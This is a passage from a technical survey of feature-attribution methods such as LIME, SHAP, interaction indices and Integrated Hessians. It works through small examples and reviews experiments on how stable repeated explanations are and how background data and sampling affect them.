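In some models, the output depends almost entirely on how the features combine. Suppose a staircase light is on when exactly one of its two switches is up, so the output is 1 for either switch alone and 0 for neither or both. If all four positions are equally likely and weighted equally, the best linear fit has a slope of zero for both switches and an intercept of 1/2. LIME would return the same surrogate for a light that always stayed at half brightness.

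A narrower neighbourhood helps here. With both switches up, LIME's slopes are $1-2q$, which is −1/3 when the weights halve and approaches −1 as the neighbourhood shrinks. A slope of −1 is right for someone who plans to move only one switch, because moving either one down raises the output by 1.

The Shapley values are nonzero. With the four positions as background data, the average output is 1/2, and it stays 1/2 when only one switch's position is known. When both switches are known to be up, it falls to 0. The interaction effect of the pair is therefore −1/2, which the Shapley values split equally, giving each switch −1/4. A dimmer described by $1-a/2-b/2$ has exactly the same attributions when both switches are up, yet moving both down would turn the dimmer fully on and leave the staircase light off.

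When both switches are up and the reference is both down, each switch's Shapley value is zero. Each switch alone adds 1, and the pair's pure effect is −2, which is split equally between them, so each gets 1 − 1 = 0. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) shows the same result for integrated gradients on a neural network that represents this function. With a baseline of zeros, the attributions are identical whether both features are on or both are off.

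### The interaction of a pair

An interaction index gives the pair a number of its own. The natural starting point is to ask how much the effect of $a$ changes when $b$ is present. If the features in $T$ are already there, the answer is

$$\Delta_{ab}(T)=\bigl[v(T\cup\{a,b\})-v(T\cup\{b\})\bigr]-\bigl[v(T\cup\{a\})-v(T)\bigr].$$

For the borrower this is again 0.2, and swapping $a$ and $b$ does not change it. A reader can reconstruct all four predictions from this value and the single effects of 0.3 and 0.1, but not from the two attributions alone.

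The size of the interaction still depends on the reference. If the four kinds of borrower are equally likely and serve as background data, the average outputs are 0.45 with nothing known, 0.65 with the missed payment known, 0.55 with the debts known, and 0.8 with both known. The interaction is then $0.8-0.65-0.55+0.45=0.05$, a quarter of its earlier value, because most of the joint effect now counts towards the single features. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that each way of dividing a model into single and joint terms corresponds to exactly one value function of the kind they study, so the interaction has no definite size until the user chooses a value function.

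With the conditional value function, an interaction can appear in a model that uses only one feature. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, with $f=x_1$, the pair's interaction is $1-1-1+1/2=-1/2$, whereas the marginal value function gives 0. *INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) calls this kind of interaction redundancy, because the features share information, and distinguishes it from synergy, but SHAP values mix the two.

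A correct number for a pair of features can also be ambiguous. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, read a negative number as redundancy and a positive one as complementarity. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, gives a counterexample to the first reading. Take an alarm that sounds if either of two detectors is on, and a safe that opens only if both keys are turned. With all positions equally likely, the interaction is −1/4 both for the alarm when both detectors are on and for the safe when only one key is turned. The detectors can replace each other, but the unturned key prevents the other key from having any effect.

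The single-feature terms distinguish the two cases, since they are 1/4 and 1/4 for the alarm but 1/4 and −1/4 for the safe. Oh proposes labeling each feature by how it acts, with labels such as "redundant", "gated" (switched off by another feature) or "amplified". On eight tabular data sets, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels. That range depends partly on the threshold for counting an effect as relevant, but it suggests that features with equal attributions often play different roles.

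### Three features and several answers

With two features, $T$ can only be empty. With three, the interaction of $a$ and $b$ can depend on whether $c$ is present, so an index has to combine the values with and without $c$. For $f=abc$ at $(1,1,1)$, with zero as the reference, the output is 1 only when all three features are present, so $\Delta_{ab}$ is 0 without $c$ and 1 with it. An index of order 2 has numbers only for single features and pairs, so it has to include the three-way effect in those numbers.

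Four properties determine the Shapley value for single features: linearity, completeness, a value of zero for unused features, and symmetry, which requires features with equal roles to get equal values. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar explain in *Faith-Shap* (2022) that the same four properties, extended to groups of features, no longer determine a unique index. Each proposed index adds a requirement or drops one.

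The *Shapley interaction index*, from game theory, treats the pair as a single player. It adds the players in random order and averages $\Delta_{ab}$ over the sets of players that come before the pair. In the example, $c$ comes before the pair half the time, so the pair gets 1/2, as do the other two pairs. The index doesn't satisfy completeness, because the single features keep their Shapley values of 1/3, which already sum to the output of 1, and the three pairs add another 3/2.

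*n-Shapley values*, by Bordt and von Luxburg, restore completeness by adjusting the numbers for smaller groups. At order 2 they keep the pair numbers and subtract half of each pair's number from the number of each feature in the pair. Each feature in the example gets $1/3-\tfrac12(1/2+1/2)=-1/6$. But after this adjustment, a single-feature number no longer has a simple meaning. All three numbers are negative, even though no feature lowers the output of $abc$ in any coalition.

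The *SHAP interaction values* in TreeSHAP are the order-2 case, computed exactly for models built from trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) arranges them in a matrix. Each pair's number is split equally between two cells, and the diagonal holds what remains of each feature's SHAP value after its pair values are subtracted. The borrower's matrix has 0.3 and 0.1 on the diagonal and 0.1 in each of the other two cells. The calculation repeats TreeSHAP for every feature, so with 50 features it takes about 50 times as long as computing SHAP values alone. Interactions among three or more features still end up in the cells for pairs and single features.

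*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes an index meant to keep joint effects out of the single-feature numbers. At order 2, the index gives each feature only the change it makes when added to the empty coalition. Each pair gets the average of $\Delta_{ab}$ over random orders, computed with the features that come before both $a$ and $b$ already present. Feature $c$ comes before both in one order out of three, so each pair gets 1/3 and each feature 0. The index is complete, but its single-feature numbers don't measure a feature's effect when other features are present.

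*Faith-Shap*, by Tsai and colleagues, extends the regression behind KernelSHAP by adding pair terms to the single-feature terms. It fits this model to the outputs of all coalitions, with the same weights and constraints as KernelSHAP. It drops the rule that keeps joint effects out of smaller groups to get a better overall fit.

| Index at order 2, for $abc$ | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
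| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| n-Shapley values | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The −1/6 comes from the regression. Faith-Shap's numbers add up to −1/6 for a coalition of one and $-2/6+1/2=1/6$ for a coalition of two, while the true output is 0 in both cases. Shapley-Taylor's numbers are exact for a coalition of one but give 1/3 for a coalition of two, and their total squared error is twice as large. The −1/6 is therefore a correction that improves the fit, and it doesn't mean that the feature does harm. n-Shapley values agree with Faith-Shap here, but not in general. For a product of four features, n-Shapley gives −1/4 to each feature and 1/3 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives −1/5 and 3/10.

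Dhamdhere and colleagues consider such negative numbers a defect. In their example, $x_1+x_2+x_3+c\,x_1x_2x_3$, each feature alone raises the output by 1. The adjusted single-feature number is $1-c/6$ by their definition (they print $1-c/3$), so it turns negative once $c$ exceeds 6. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 1 and each pair $c/3$. They also give the example of a majority vote among three people. Two votes reinforce each other if the third person votes no, but one of them is superfluous if the third person votes yes. These cases cancel in the Shapley interaction index, which gives every pair zero. At order 2, n-Shapley values therefore make a majority vote look like a model that adds a third for each yes, while Shapley-Taylor assigns the whole output to the pairs.

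Tsai and colleagues give an example that favours their own index, Faith-Shap. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each contributes 1, but every pair loses 0.1 through friction. Nobody achieves anything alone, so Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0. It divides the whole output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, at +0.1 each, which makes it look as if people help each other. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the actual 1 and −0.1. If each pair loses 0.2 instead, the group's output is zero and so are all of Shapley-Taylor's values.

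Both sides' examples are good, but neither side's show that the other index is wrong. Shapley-Taylor suits a reader who wants to know what a feature does by itself, starting from the reference, while Faith-Shap suits one who wants a short formula that approximates the model across many coalitions. Users who get pair numbers from software need to know which index produced them before interpreting their signs.

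The choice of value function also affects interaction scores. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that with the marginal value function, Shapley-Taylor gives zero to features the model ignores, but with the conditional one it does not necessarily do so.

### Interactions that leak into single-feature terms

*Integrated Hessians*, by Janizek and colleagues, extends integrated gradients to pairs. The attribution of feature $i$ is itself a function of the input, so they apply integrated gradients to it a second time and ask how much feature $j$ contributed to the attribution of $i$. For two different features,

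$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta .$$

All the entries, including the diagonal ones $\Gamma_{ii}$, sum to the prediction minus the output at the baseline. For the light with both switches up, the pair's entries are negative, so the method distinguishes this case from the one with both switches down.

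The method needs second derivatives, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they are defined. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve close to it, without retraining the network. The explanation therefore describes a slightly different network from the one in use.

The product $ab$ at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zero, shows a more basic difficulty. Integrated gradients gives $a$ and $b$ half of the product each. Applying it again splits each half equally between the two features, so $\Gamma_{aa}$, $\Gamma_{ab}$, $\Gamma_{ba}$ and $\Gamma_{bb}$ are all 1/4. Janizek and colleagues interpret the diagonal entries as main effects, meaning what is left of a feature's attribution after subtracting its interactions. But neither feature has any effect alone, so the diagonal entries here contain half of the interaction. In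 the borrower model, the main effects come out as 0.35 and 0.15 instead of 0.3 and 0.1, and the pair gets 0.1 in total instead of 0.2.

This leakage is Baniecki and colleagues' main criticism of methods that apply an attribution method to its own output. They credit Lundstrom and Razaviyayn with an earlier theoretical study of it. Their example is $x_1+x_1x_2^2$ with a baseline of zero. At $(1,1)$ the correct single-feature terms are 1 and 0, and the interaction is 1.

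| Method | Term for $x_1$ | Term for $x_2$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 10/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 5/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A user can't correct for the leakage by doubling the pair numbers, because the share that leaks depends on the form of the interaction. With Integrated Hessians, a feature with no interactions always keeps its ordinary attribution. The method is therefore still useful for finding interacting pairs, but it can greatly understate how much they matter.

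As a remedy, Baniecki and colleagues propose holding feature $i$ at its actual value and adding the other features around it. The attribution of $i$ when all the others are absent is its single-feature term. The change in that attribution when $j$ is added, averaged as in a Shapley value, measures the influence of $j$ on $i$. With Shapley values as the underlying method, this gives the same single-feature terms as Shapley-Taylor but splits each pair's number into the influence of $j$ on $i$ and that of $i$ on $j$. The approach works for any attribution method, but it has the same weakness as Shapley-Taylor in the task for eleven people, where nobody achieves anything alone.

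Leakage also occurs in methods that aren't applied twice. n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap separate single and joint effects perfectly with only two features, but in the three-way example, the −1/6 in a single-feature term is part of a joint effect. Raising the order to 3 removes it.

### When all the indices agree

The indices differ only when the model being explained has interactions among more features than the largest group they score. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this using generalized additive models, which are sums of arbitrary functions of single features. A model of order 2 also includes functions of pairs. If the explained model has no interactions among more than $n$ features, then n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order $n$ all return the same terms. The proof requires the marginal value function, or the conditional one with independent features.

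For $n=1$, this strongly supports ordinary SHAP. If the model has no interactions, each attribution depends only on its own feature, and plotting the attributions of many cases traces the model's curve for that feature. Bordt and von Luxburg trained such a model on travel data and found that KernelSHAP's values lay almost exactly on its curve, including the steps.

Enouen and Liu prove a converse for the conditional value function. SHAP lets a user answer every question about a class of models only if the class contains no interactions, and Faith-Shap of order $k$ does so only if it contains none among more than $k$ features. The positive half, that the attributions are enough when there are no such interactions, can hold only if the user has the attributions for all inputs, because Bilodeau and colleagues' single-input counterexamples also have no interactions.

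As a practical check, they suggest training an additive model on the same data. If it easily matches the accuracy or the predictions of the original model, they say, SHAP can generally be trusted on that data set. Matching the predictions is a sensible test, but matching the accuracy is not enough. In Bordt and von Luxburg's experiments, nearest-neighbour classifiers tended to be less accurate than additive models but contained a very high degree of interaction. Someone who saw that the additive model did at least as well might wrongly conclude that the classifier was also additive.

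Trained models vary greatly in how much interaction they contain. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest predicting income relied on very high degrees of interaction, that gradient-boosted trees relied on intermediate degrees, and that the amount differed between data sets. Pelegrina and colleagues cite them as showing that higher-order interactions "barely exist" in explanations of single predictions, but the results don't support so general a statement.

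### The number of terms

One could avoid most of these disputes by reporting larger groups, but the explanation grows quickly.

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |

An explanation with 45 numbers for pairs of features is hard to read, and one with 4,950 is useful only to software that sorts them. The effects of larger groups are also harder to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover checkerboard patterns, which consist of a single joint effect, using up to a million samples to estimate the value function. They could measure a three-way effect precisely, but could only detect a seven-way effect reliably, not measure it precisely. With too few samples, their estimates contained nonexistent interactions among fewer features.

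Other algorithms search for the largest interactions without computing every pair. A simpler method is to shortlist features by their ordinary attributions and look for interactions only among those. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this for their text models, using integrated gradients to make the shortlist. This saves a lot of computation, but it can discard features that interact. With both switches down as the baseline, each switch of the staircase light has an attribution of zero, so neither would make the shortlist.

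## Experiments that run the same explanation twice

Most of the attributions discussed so far were exact. In practice, LIME and KernelSHAP usually estimate them from random samples, so two runs on the same model and input can give different numbers. LIME samples altered copies of the input. KernelSHAP samples coalitions when there are too many to evaluate, and users often pick a hundred or so random rows from the training set as background data.

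The borrower with a missed payment and large debts shows how sampling coalitions can add noise. KernelSHAP fixes the total at 0.6. Suppose it then samples only one coalition. If that coalition contains only the missed payment, which raises the risk by 0.3 on its own, the estimate is 0.3 for the missed payment and 0.3 for the debts. If it contains only the debts, which raise the risk by 0.1 on their own, the estimate is 0.5 for the missed payment and 0.1 for the debts. The exact values are 0.4 and 0.2, but both estimates pass the completeness check because they sum to 0.6. For the additive model $0.2+0.4a+0.2b$, either coalition would give exactly 0.4 and 0.2, so the noise in this example comes entirely from the interaction.

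### Early experiments with LIME

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on the same input and counted how often each feature reached the top three. They used artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and a different set of three features mattered in each. When they explained a random forest trained on these data, the selected features varied from run to run. LIME also tended to pick the features that separated the regions and to miss those that mattered within a region. More samples would reduce the variation between runs, but LIME would still miss the locally important features, because that problem depends on the neighbourhood width. When the samples came from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide, LIME picked the three locally important features of one input.

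On real data the results were mixed. For a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on electronics from posts on cryptography, LIME selected the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in all 100 runs on one document, but the words it selected for another document were uninformative. Zhang and colleagues also trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Over 50 runs, LIME consistently selected juvenile felonies, prior offences, days in jail, race and age. Zhang and colleagues consider these explanations trustworthy, partly because the selection hardly changed, but that agreement shows only that sampling noise was small.

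Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two scores for repeated runs, each from 0 to 100. The *Variables Stability Index* (VSI) is the average share of selected features that two runs have in common. If two runs each select seven features and share five, that pair scores 71. The *Coefficients Stability Index* (CSI) measures how often two runs' 95% confidence intervals for the same feature's coefficient overlap.

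Visani and colleagues tried the two stability indices on a credit model trained on loan applications from several Italian institutions. For one customer, ten runs of LIME agreed well under one choice of neighbourhood width and penalty, and badly under another. The calculation took about ten seconds on a laptop. They also use both indices in OptiLIME, their method for choosing the width.

The CSI can understate noise because two correctly calculated 95% intervals for the same quantity overlap about 99% of the time, however wide they are. If LIME draws too few samples, its coefficients vary more, but the intervals also widen, and the score can stay close to 100. The index therefore detects differences that exceed the regression's own estimate of its error, and can miss large differences when that estimate is also large. More recent work still compares sets of selected features, as the VSI does,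 and also checks whether features keep their rank.

### SHAP rankings for the same prediction

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on SHAP with four data sets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, gradient-boosted trees, a standard neural network and the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables. They kept the trained model fixed and explained each test case five times, each time drawing a new random background of 100 rows, a size widely used in SHAP's own tutorials. This gave ten pairs of explanations per case.

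For each pair, they measured the Euclidean distance between the two lists of attributions and compared the rankings. To judge whether a difference was large, they simulated random explanations. For distances, the simulation divided a total attribution of 0.4 among the features at random, with most of it usually going to the same group of features. For rankings, it scrambled a common order, and each additional pair of swapped features made a ranking less likely by a constant factor. They varied the settings of both simulations and used the lowest average disagreement as the reference level.

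By distance, SHAP looked stable, since the share of pairs above the reference level rounded to 0% for every data set and model. The top-three features changed much more often. KernelSHAP's results for the FT-Transformer, which had the highest rates of the five model types, were:

| Data set | Cases | Features | Pairs above the top-three reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% |
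| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% |

The contrast between 0% and 49% is partly due to the reference levels. For ten features, their formula puts the distance level at about 0.125. On Give Me Some Credit, a data set of borrowers, a single run was on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from an explanation that used all the training data, so hardly any pair could have reached 0.125. The top-three level is so low that replacing one feature exceeds it. The percentages in the table are therefore the shares of pairs whose top-three sets were not identical.

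The strongest result, which doesn't depend on a reference level, is that the leading feature differed between runs in 42.9% of pairs on Give Me Some Credit. For 67.7% of borrowers, the leading feature was not the same in all five runs. The pairwise rate was much lower on Diabetes (5.9%) and German Credit (4.4%).

In one example, the model gives a German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run of the explanation ranked the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. She is an extreme case, since for the median applicant in the same data set, three features reached the top three in at least four of the five runs.

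In three of the data sets, most or all of this variation should come from the background rows, because KernelSHAP could use up to 1,024 coalitions, enough to cover every coalition of ten features. German Credit has 65,536 coalitions, so sampling them adds noise too. Hwang and colleagues, however, do not attribute all the variation to the background rows, because the software's seed does not fully control which coalitions are drawn. In another test, on heart recordings with 278 features, 1,024 coalitions are a tiny fraction of the total. The top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of runs, and the set of top three features differed in 78% to 84%.

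They also retrained each model with new random seeds while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. On the two small data sets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, with some exceptions among the models. On the two large ones, redrawing the background had the larger effect. Retrained models may behave differently, so their explanations should sometimes differ, but the user learns nothing about a model when two runs on it give different explanations.

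Confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) generally had more stable explanations than those between 0.4 and 0.6, but the reverse was true for several types of model on Give Me Some Credit. Only 6.7% of borrowers in that data set had serious payment trouble. If the model gives someone a risk of 0.03 and the average is 0.07, the ten attributions must sum to −0.04. Most of them will probably be tiny and close together, so a small error can reorder them.

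Hwang and colleagues note that exceeding a reference level is neither a test of statistical significance nor evidence of harm. The levels depend on the simulations' assumptions, and the ten pairs for each case are not independent because they come from only five runs. These are good reasons not to treat 49% as a general rate for SHAP, but they don't justify running SHAP once with 100 background rows and telling a borrower which feature mattered most.

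### Why rankings flip when the numbers barely move

A ranking depends on the gaps between attributions, which can be much smaller than the attributions. Suppose two features have exact attributions of 0.40 and 0.37, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, about 10% of each attribution. The estimated gap then has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\times 0.04=0.057$. It is negative about 30% of the time, and the two features are then ranked in the wrong order.

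Taking four times as many samples halves the noise to 0.02, but the order still reverses about 14% of the time. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the attributions, so if the second attribution were 0.397 instead of 0.37, the user would need a hundred times as many samples for the same reliability. If the two attributions are equal, no number of samples can settle their order, so a ranked list is the wrong way to present them.

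Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, turn this reasoning into a measure. They run an explainer 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's attribution. The separability of two features is 1 minus the area that their distributions share, divided by the total area that they cover. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\Delta$ apart, it equals

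$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The attributions of 0.40 and 0.37 have a separability of 0.45, which rises to 0.71 with four times the samples.

An explanation is *k-stable* if $k$ is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold. Conti and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9, which requires a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. With that gap, the order would reverse in only about 3% of runs. The two features in the example would need about thirteen times the original number of samples to meet this threshold.

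Conti and colleagues compared explainers on four tabular data sets. For random forests, SHAP was at least as stable as LIME in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the data set, while LIME was at least as stable as SHAP in at most 36%. On a diabetes data set, SHAP gave practically the same attributions in every run. Conti and colleagues appear to have kept the same background data throughout, which would exclude the main source of noise in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues and could explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict.

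Their measure can also help users decide how many features to report. On data about customers who cancel a service, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60% of cases, but its top four were in only about 30%, so an unordered list of six would be more reliable there than a list of four. Conti and colleagues point out that a high score does not make an explanation faithful.

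### Drawing more coalitions, or better ones

The most direct remedy is to use more samples. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) found that KernelSHAP's error on census data was almost entirely random variation rather than bias. As with LIME, halving the noise takes four times as many samples.

They also proposed *paired sampling*, which reduces noise for the same number of model evaluations. Whenever KernelSHAP draws a coalition, it also uses the complement, which contains all the other features. For the borrower, if it draws the missed payment alone, it also uses the debts alone, and the regression then returns exactly 0.4 and 0.2. The errors that a two-way interaction causes in a coalition and its complement cancel in the fit. With enough pairs to determine all the coefficients, only interactions among three or more features still cause noise.

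On Covert and Lee's four data sets, KernelSHAP needed 2.5 to 14 times as many samples without pairing as with it to reach the same accuracy, and about nine times as many on average. *Shapley Values* (2025) proves that pairing helps for large samples, and in its example 256 samples gave very accurate estimates on average. The standard SHAP software already uses paired sampling, so most users get this improvement by default.

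Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, change how KernelSHAP samples coalitions. With ten features, KernelSHAP usually draws coalitions of one or nine features 39% of the time. Their method, Leverage SHAP, reduces this share to 22% by making every coalition size equally likely, and it adjusts the regression weights to compensate. It bases the new probabilities on leverage scores, which measure how much each data point can influence a regression.

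On eight data sets, Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the SHAP software for the same number of model evaluations. The typical error was therefore about 30% lower, roughly the gain from doubling the number of samples. On the data set with the largest errors, with ten evaluations per feature, the average error relative to the size of the attributions was about 34% for basic KernelSHAP, 15% for the SHAP software and 12% for Leverage SHAP.

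Musco and Witter also prove that the number of evaluations needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of features. Their error bound depends on how well an additive model fits the outputs for all coalitions, and in their experiments every regression-based method became less accurate as this fit got worse. SHAP values therefore tend to be noisier for models with strong interactions, which are also harder to describe with one number per feature.

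Covert and Lee estimate the noise during sampling by comparing estimates from small batches. They stop when the largest standard deviation is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions, and report a 95% interval for each feature. Estimating the noise adds almost no running time. But if the attributions range from 0 to 0.4, the stopping rule allows a standard deviation of 0.004, and two features at 0.400 and 0.397 would still swap ranks in about 30% of runs.

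Zhou, Hooker and Wang's Stabilized LIME (2021) adds samples until a statistical test indicates that another run would select the same features. The number of samples therefore varies from input to input and can become very large when two features are nearly tied. The method is abbreviated S-LIME, as is a different method by Gaudel and colleagues.

Better sampling of coalitions cannot remove noise caused by the background data. It would do little for the borrowers in the Give Me Some Credit dataset, because KernelSHAP's budget already covered all their coalitions.

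### Changing the background data

Using more background rows reduces the disagreement. For the FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, Hwang and colleagues used all 313 training rows as the background, and the share rounded to zero. On German Credit, the share was still 9% to 13% for the two neural networks with the full training set, because KernelSHAP was sampling coalitions.

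The computing time is considerable but depends on how many cases need explaining. Explaining 9,000 borrowers with 100 background rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take two and a half minutes per borrower and 16 days for all of them. A bank can easily run a calculation of that length for a refusal that a customer disputes, even if it can't do so for every prediction.

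Compress Then Explain (CTE), which Baniecki and others published in 2025, chooses a small background of rows that together resemble the whole data set. With 100 rows on Give Me Some Credit, it reduced disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% of pairs to 32.0%, but on Diabetes and German Credit, disagreement was slightly higher than with random rows. Switching to the conditional value function doesn't eliminate disagreement either, because estimating conditional values also involves random draws. On Diabetes, conditional Shapley values gave identical top-three sets in 84% of pairs, compared with 77% for marginal ones.

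K-means removes much more of the variation. It sorts the training rows into groups and replaces each group with one typical row, which KernelSHAP weights by the size of the group. The typical rows hardly change from run to run, so the attributions are steady. But they differ from the attributions computed with all the training rows, because a model's output for a typical row is generally not its average output for the rows in the group.

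Suppose a model outputs 1 if a person's debts exceed 10,000 euros and 0 otherwise. Nine people in a group owe 5,000 and one owes 40,000. The model's average output for the group is 0.1, so someone with debts of 40,000 should get an attribution of 0.9. K-means summarises the group by its mean, 8,500, which the SHAP software rounds to the nearest observed value, 5,000. The model outputs 0 for this row, so the attribution is 1 in every run.

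Hwang and colleagues compared each method with an explanation that used the full training data as background. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the set of top three features differed from the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons with K-means, 16% with CTE and 6% with random rows. They also found large differences for the neural networks, but some of these reflect slightly different outputs from the networks in the two sets of runs, a problem that does not affect the decision tree result.

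The K-means attributions compare a borrower with a set of typical profiles, whereas attributions based on the full training data compare her with the actual population. The K-means attributions are not necessarily wrong, and a user may prefer the comparison with typical profiles, but getting stable attributions is not a good reason to choose it.

### Explanations with no random draws

Exact methods such as TreeSHAP have no sampling noise for a fixed model and background, though their attributions can still change if the user draws a new background. Musco and Witter used TreeSHAP to compute the correct values for their tests. Hwang and colleagues used general-purpose explainers for all their models, including the tree models, so that the comparisons would be fair.

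Zafar and Khan's 2019 deterministic LIME removes the random draws from LIME. As Visani and colleagues describe it, the method clusters the training data and fits the surrogate to existing rows near the explained input instead of random copies. Every run gives the same result, but the surrogate may be a poor approximation where there are few training rows. Unusual applicants are in those regions, and they may be the ones who most need a good explanation.

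Fixing the random seed also makes LIME and KernelSHAP repeatable without extra computation, so an auditor can reproduce the numbers on record. But the result is still a single random draw, and a different seed might have put another feature first. Anyone who checks an explanation by rerunning it with the same seed won't see this variation.

### Reporting the variation

A user can report the noise instead of removing it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (*Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, 2020) use Bayesian statistics to put a credible interval around each attribution, a range that probably contains the value unlimited sampling would give. Hwang and colleagues object that the evaluation of this method does not cover disagreement between rankings. The intervals would still be a clear improvement on a bare list, because a reader can at least see when two features are too close to rank.

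An interval for sampling noise does not account for the model's uncertainty about its prediction. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that LIME explains the model's output as a single number and ignores this uncertainty. A precise explanation of an uncertain prediction may therefore give readers false confidence.

Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs. For the German Credit applicant with a predicted risk of 94%, their report includes these rows:

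| Feature | Median attribution | Range over five runs | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 |

The report also lists a "stable core" of features that reach the top three in at least four of the five runs, but this applicant has none. The empty list is less misleading than either of the two conflicting lists, but it does not explain why the model rates her a bad risk.

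Five runs take five times as much computation as one, but averaging them improves the estimate. If KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition, each attribution is an average over the background rows, so the mean of five explanations with 100 rows each is exactly the explanation that all 500 rows would have given. For the same reason, the software could estimate the noise from the choice of background rows in a single run, by calculating a separate attribution for each of the 100 rows and measuring how much they vary.

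## Experiments that change the input, its encoding, the baseline or the trained model

When only the random seed changes, any difference between two explanations is noise. Researchers have also changed the input slightly, recoded a feature, picked another baseline or retrained the model. The correct attributions may then change too, so a difference counts against an explanation method only if it is larger than the change in the correct attributions.

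### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. They measured this by the largest change in attribution per unit change of input:

$$L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the list of attributions at $x$. A value of 5 means that for some input within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, the attributions differ from those at $x$ by five times the distance between the two inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the measure only to compare methods and do not say what value counts as good.

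In one study, LIME and SHAP gave steady explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network differed considerably between neighbouring inputs. Adding slight noise to images of handwritten digits hardly changed the network's confidence, but it changed the attributions of every method, and LIME's changed most. Gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, were generally steadier than LIME and SHAP.

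Some of that gap may be sampling noise. Suppose two runs of LIME on the same input differ by 0.02. If the second run instead uses an input 0.001 away, the measure is 0.02 / 0.001 = 20, even if the exact attributions are identical. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report fixing the random seed. But they searched for the worst neighbour with only 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP, against 200 for the faster methods, so they may have missed worse cases.

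A more basic objection is that a faithful explanation must change where the model's output changes. Suppose a one-feature model outputs 1 above 0.5 and 0 below it, with half the background data on each side. SHAP gives the feature −0.5 at 0.499 and +0.5 at 0.501. Both attributions are correct, but they differ by 1 over a distance of 0.002, so the measure is at least $1/0.002=500$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used random forests for their tests on standard tabular data, and a random forest's output changes only in such steps.

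Completeness makes this general. With a fixed reference, the changes in the $M$ attributions must sum to the change in output, so

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|\ \ge\ \frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

If the output of a four-feature model changes by 0.2, its SHAP attributions must move a Euclidean distance of at least 0.1. The same bound applies to any complete attribution method.

Attributions can correctly change even when the prediction does not. For $f=x_1+x_2$, raising $x_1$ by 0.1 and lowering $x_2$ by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, but the first feature now contributes 0.1 more and the second 0.1 less.

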